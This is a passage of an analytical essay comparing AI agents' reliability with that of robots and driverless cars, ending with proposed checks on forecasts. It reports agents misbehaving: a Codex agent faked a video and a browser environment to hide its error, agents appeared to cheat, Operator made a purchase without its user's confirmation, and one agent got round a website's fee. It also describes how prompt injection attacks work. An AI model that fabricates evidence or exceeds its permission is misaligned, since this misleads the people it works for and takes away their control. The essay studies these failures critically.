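Running more copies doesn't make slow-developing failures appear sooner, however. A thousand copies that each run for an hour would not reveal an error like the invented meeting in Project Vend, which came after weeks of work. Testers could simulate weeks of work, but they would have to simulate the customers as well. Copies that all start from the same tidy files also encounter only the situations in those files.

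Some evidence suggests that agents cope with long running times better than robots did. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed the report critically in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines, and Google's software killed and restarted agents that got stuck. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat. Google did not define human intervention or release the code or logs. The reviewers still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. But nobody outside Google can tell how often the agents needed a restart or a person's help. Many robot papers left out this information too.

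Driverless cars can already be updated all at once, so this ability separates software agents from robots less than it seems to. An update can also cause a problem that the next one has to fix, as Waymo's school-bus failures showed. Resets are an advantage when an agent works on files, but a reset can't undo an email that a customer has read or a payment that has left the bank.

### When someone can check the work

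Much digital work is easy to check. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, describes an example in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He asked ChatGPT which library functions to call in a program for a new Apple chip. The names it gave looked right, but the functions did not exist, so the linker, the tool that joins a program to its libraries, rejected them. Few robots have had such a quick and strict check on their work.

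The linker worked as a check because ChatGPT had no control over it. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a check that failed because the agent did control it. Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and made a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. A less suspicious user would have accepted the video, but Luu repeated the steps by hand and the bug did not appear. The agent had built an artificial browser environment that faked the bug. Its next answer was correct, and Luu thought the agent had still saved a lot of time.

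Many jobs also have no equivalent of a linker. No program can establish whether a contract is wise or whether a letter will calm an angry customer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite their own trial of open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The trial covered only one, demanding kind of work, so it is limited evidence about office jobs, but it fits the contrast between the successful code rewrites and the businesses that lost money.

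### What general knowledge adds

Patel's harder objection to Karpathy was that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, and language models now supply both. Giving an agent a new job might then be like moving a working driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much of either the models supply. He accepted that they are more general than a driving system but thought they still had many gaps.

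This objection applies strongly to the older robots. RHINO's software contained only what its engineers had put there about stools and pranksters, while a language model has learned about both from text. Cruise had not prepared its cars for a pedestrian trapped underneath, but a current model would probably mention that possibility if asked what could go wrong after a collision.

But an agent doesn't always act on what it knows. The shop agent resumed offering discounts days after agreeing to stop, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, a change of wording made some models do much worse. General knowledge should therefore reduce failures in which a system doesn't recognise its situation more than those in which it does but still acts wrongly.

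### The march of nines

Karpathy's explanation for the slow progress of self-driving is that a demonstration is much easier than a product when failures are costly. Carnegie Mellon had a truck that drove itself in 1986. Around 2014 an early Waymo car gave Karpathy a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the problem was nearly solved. In his account, a system that works 90 percent of the time has its first "nine", 99 percent is the second, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. As a formula,

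work needed = c × log₁₀(1 ÷ failure rate)

where c is the work for one nine. A system that handles 10,000 tasks fails 1,000 times with one nine, 100 times with two and 10 times with three. The second nine prevents 900 failures and the third only 90, for the same work. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is one engineer's impression, not a measurement, but it is close to what the long tail would produce. Even if it holds, each nine arrives sooner if a company doubles its engineering effort or if AI does much of the engineering.

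How many nines an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their output. One nine may be enough when someone does that. If an unsupervised agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and is allowed at most one serious error a month, it can make only one such error in about 3 million tasks, which is six and a half nines.

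Karpathy had also told Patel that agents would take about a decade to work well enough to employ like an intern. His view of programming changed within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reported his conclusion that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported that by March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months.

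The change is evidence against his timetable, at least for programming, where checks are quick. It is weaker evidence against the march of nines, because he reported what the agents could do but gave no failure rate. He also kept a person in charge. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of his later views, quotes him as saying that professionals are "still responsible for your software just as before".

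### Whether rapid progress closes the gap

Driverless cars did become dependable, and agents are improving much faster than the cars did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, expects agents to keep improving quickly. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, his reply to the interview, he calls it "rather unlikely" that progress will stall soon and leave AI as a normal technology. In November 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that they might not. If they do arrive that soon, thirty years of robot logs will be a poor guide, because the agents will have changed before most companies finish a trial.

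Rabanser and colleagues dispute the claim that capable agents will automatically be reliable. They accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. This argument works for benchmarks but is weaker for a company whose work stays the same. Processing invoices, for example, doesn't get harder each year, so a model far more capable than the job requires may become reliable enough at it. On CORE-Bench, for instance, the more accurate agents were also more consistent.

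In December, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence of a leading model but had become less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but that user expects rapid progress.

Forecasts based on the Remote Labor Index depend heavily on the choice of curve. The best score on the index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months. The failure rate fell to 0.6 times its earlier value, and if it falls by the same proportion again, agents will succeed at 65 percent of the projects in December 2027. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by a factor of 27, and if they do so again, the success rate will be 95 percent. Two data points can't show which curve is right. Someone who expects slow progress would bet on a result near 65 percent, while someone who expects capability to close the gap would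 bet on one near 95 percent.

### What agents have already shown

With one clear exception, the comparisons between agents' tests and real use mostly support the argument's conclusion. GPT-5.4 received help more often on ordinary papers than expected from its CORE-Bench score. Agents also made money in a simulated business and lost it in the real start-ups, though the tasks were very different.

The exception is Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models behaved worse in safety tests than in real use. Safety testers look for problems, so their tests can be harder than ordinary work. The conclusion should therefore be limited to tests that are easier than real use, with clean tasks, fresh files and expert handlers. Most capability benchmarks have at least one of these features.

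The argument predicts extra failures in three places, and the evidence is clearest for unnoticed errors. The false police tip went undiscovered for 72 days, and Luu's agent produced evidence that concealed its own mistake. The security tests provide some support for rare situations, because a wrongly configured connection put the models in a situation that their instructions had ruled out.

The evidence on handovers is the thinnest. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get from its user, which is a failed handover. But most accounts of agents at work don't include a count of how often people helped, so driverless cars provide better data on handovers.

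### Where agents could do worse than robots

Robots share flaws too, as the power cut in San Francisco showed, but one AI model may run as millions of copies in otherwise unrelated companies. Suppose a million copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, there will be about 100 every day, and companies can plan for them. If all the errors have one shared cause, the average will be the same, but there will be none on almost every day and a million on one day in about 27 years. A month-long trial with 1,000 copies would probably reveal about three independent errors, but it would have a 99.7 percent chance of missing the shared one.

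Agents also read text that strangers write. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow it as if it came from its user. RHINO's visitors could block its sensors but could not command its motors. An average failure rate is little use against an attacker who can keep trying. If one hostile message in 1,000 works, an attacker who tries 3,000 different messages has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then send it to every copy of the agent. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so an agent could do well on all twelve of their metrics and still be easy to hijack. Slow adoption by companies gives only partial protection because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to change before they cause harm.

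Errors that are rare per unit of work become frequent when an agent works fast. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, and that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would reach its next mistake much sooner because it never stops producing code. An agent working 100 times as fast as a person would do seven years of work in 26 days, and a thousand copies together would do it in 37 minutes. Supervisors would therefore have less time to notice one error before the next.

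Robots often stop by themselves when something goes wrong, because they hit an obstacle or run out of battery. People nearby can also intervene. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that anyone in a warehouse can grab one of his company's robots and redirect it. Someone who receives a strange message from a software agent can't physically redirect it, but engineers can build substitutes, such as spending limits and a switch that cancels the agent's passwords. Stopping is not always safe, however. Brooks notes that a walking humanoid robot may fall on someone if a button cuts its power, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than before.

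The last difference is that a capable agent can carry out the wrong task very well. A robot that misunderstands its job usually gets stuck before it does much damage, although the Cruise taxi that pulled over with a woman underneath is an exception. The agent that found a way round a government website's fee needed skill to do so, and a more capable agent would have been more likely to manage it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues something its user does not want. A company's reliability figures could therefore rise while this kind of failure gets worse.

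### The forecasts of Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor

Brooks publishes dated predictions and scores them himself. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would operate in fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In 2026 he agreed to count services that use remote helpers, which made the prediction easier to disprove, but he still expects it to hold. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to add about 40 in 2027 to prove him wrong.

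He also predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that can get around almost any American home, and that before 2035 no affordable product would do it. As of mid-2026 he had seen no such demonstration. Figure AI tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes about two months later, but it is debatable whether those homes had enough steps and clutter to count. A "no earlier than" prediction is fairly safe because it holds even if the thing never happens. His predictions are useful because they contrast with those of companies that promised earlier dates.

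Brooks also forecasts that, in the decade to 2036, the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless taxis make a profit. He expects companies to surround language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", and to compete over those mechanisms. He cites coding assistants as an early success of this approach. Project Vend's fixed procedure for quoting prices is another small example. Boxing an agent in is much like giving a car an operational design domain, since both make the world the system works in less open.

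In August 2026, Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use. Linux development began in 1991, for example, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten such cycles, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. History is a reasonable starting point, but his reply included no measurement of how fast companies are adopting agents. Karpathy, who shares much of Brooks's caution, granted that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical.

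Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, more because of organisations than because of the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, classes AI with electricity and the internet as transformative but normal. It argues that companies first have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. With Bommasani, they wrote in November 2026 that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They therefore agree with Mowshowitz about the trend but disagree about how much change it will bring.

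The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that dangerous fields adopt AI slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. The dispute depends heavily on whether skill at clean, checkable tasks carries over to messy ones. In a podcast recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) called the nature of the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI that matches people at most work.

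### How to check the predictions

Most of these disagreements could shrink with data that companies already have in their agents' logs. The table gives checks for five predictions.

| Prediction | Check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores overstate reliability in use | Run one agent on a benchmark and on 200 consecutive real jobs of the same kind | Similar success rates |
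| Long running times add failures | Give the agent equally hard tasks on its first day and in its fourth week, without a reset | No rise in errors |
| Handovers cause many failures | Log every request to a person, the wait and the outcome | Handovers fail no more often than other steps |
| Many errors go unnoticed | Have experts recheck 300 random jobs that the company counted as successes | No errors, which puts the rate below about 1 percent |
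| Open-ended work lags behind checkable work | Repeat the trial of AI research with each new model | Reviewers accept the papers |

Two hundred jobs are enough to detect a moderate gap between an agent's benchmark score and its success rate on real jobs. If the agent succeeds at 90 percent of them, the true rate probably lies between 86 and 94 percent, so a benchmark score of 97 percent would be too high. The jobs have to be consecutive, because a company that chooses them afterwards could leave out the messy ones.

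The count of human help should include people who don't see themselves as supervisors. Brooks describes gig workers who earn about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open on a Waymo car. An office will have equivalents, such as the colleague who renames files so the agent can find them.

The experts rechecking the successes should use the original records, not the agent's summary or, as Luu found, its video. If the gap shrinks from one model to the next on the same jobs, that will be good evidence that capability brings reliability.
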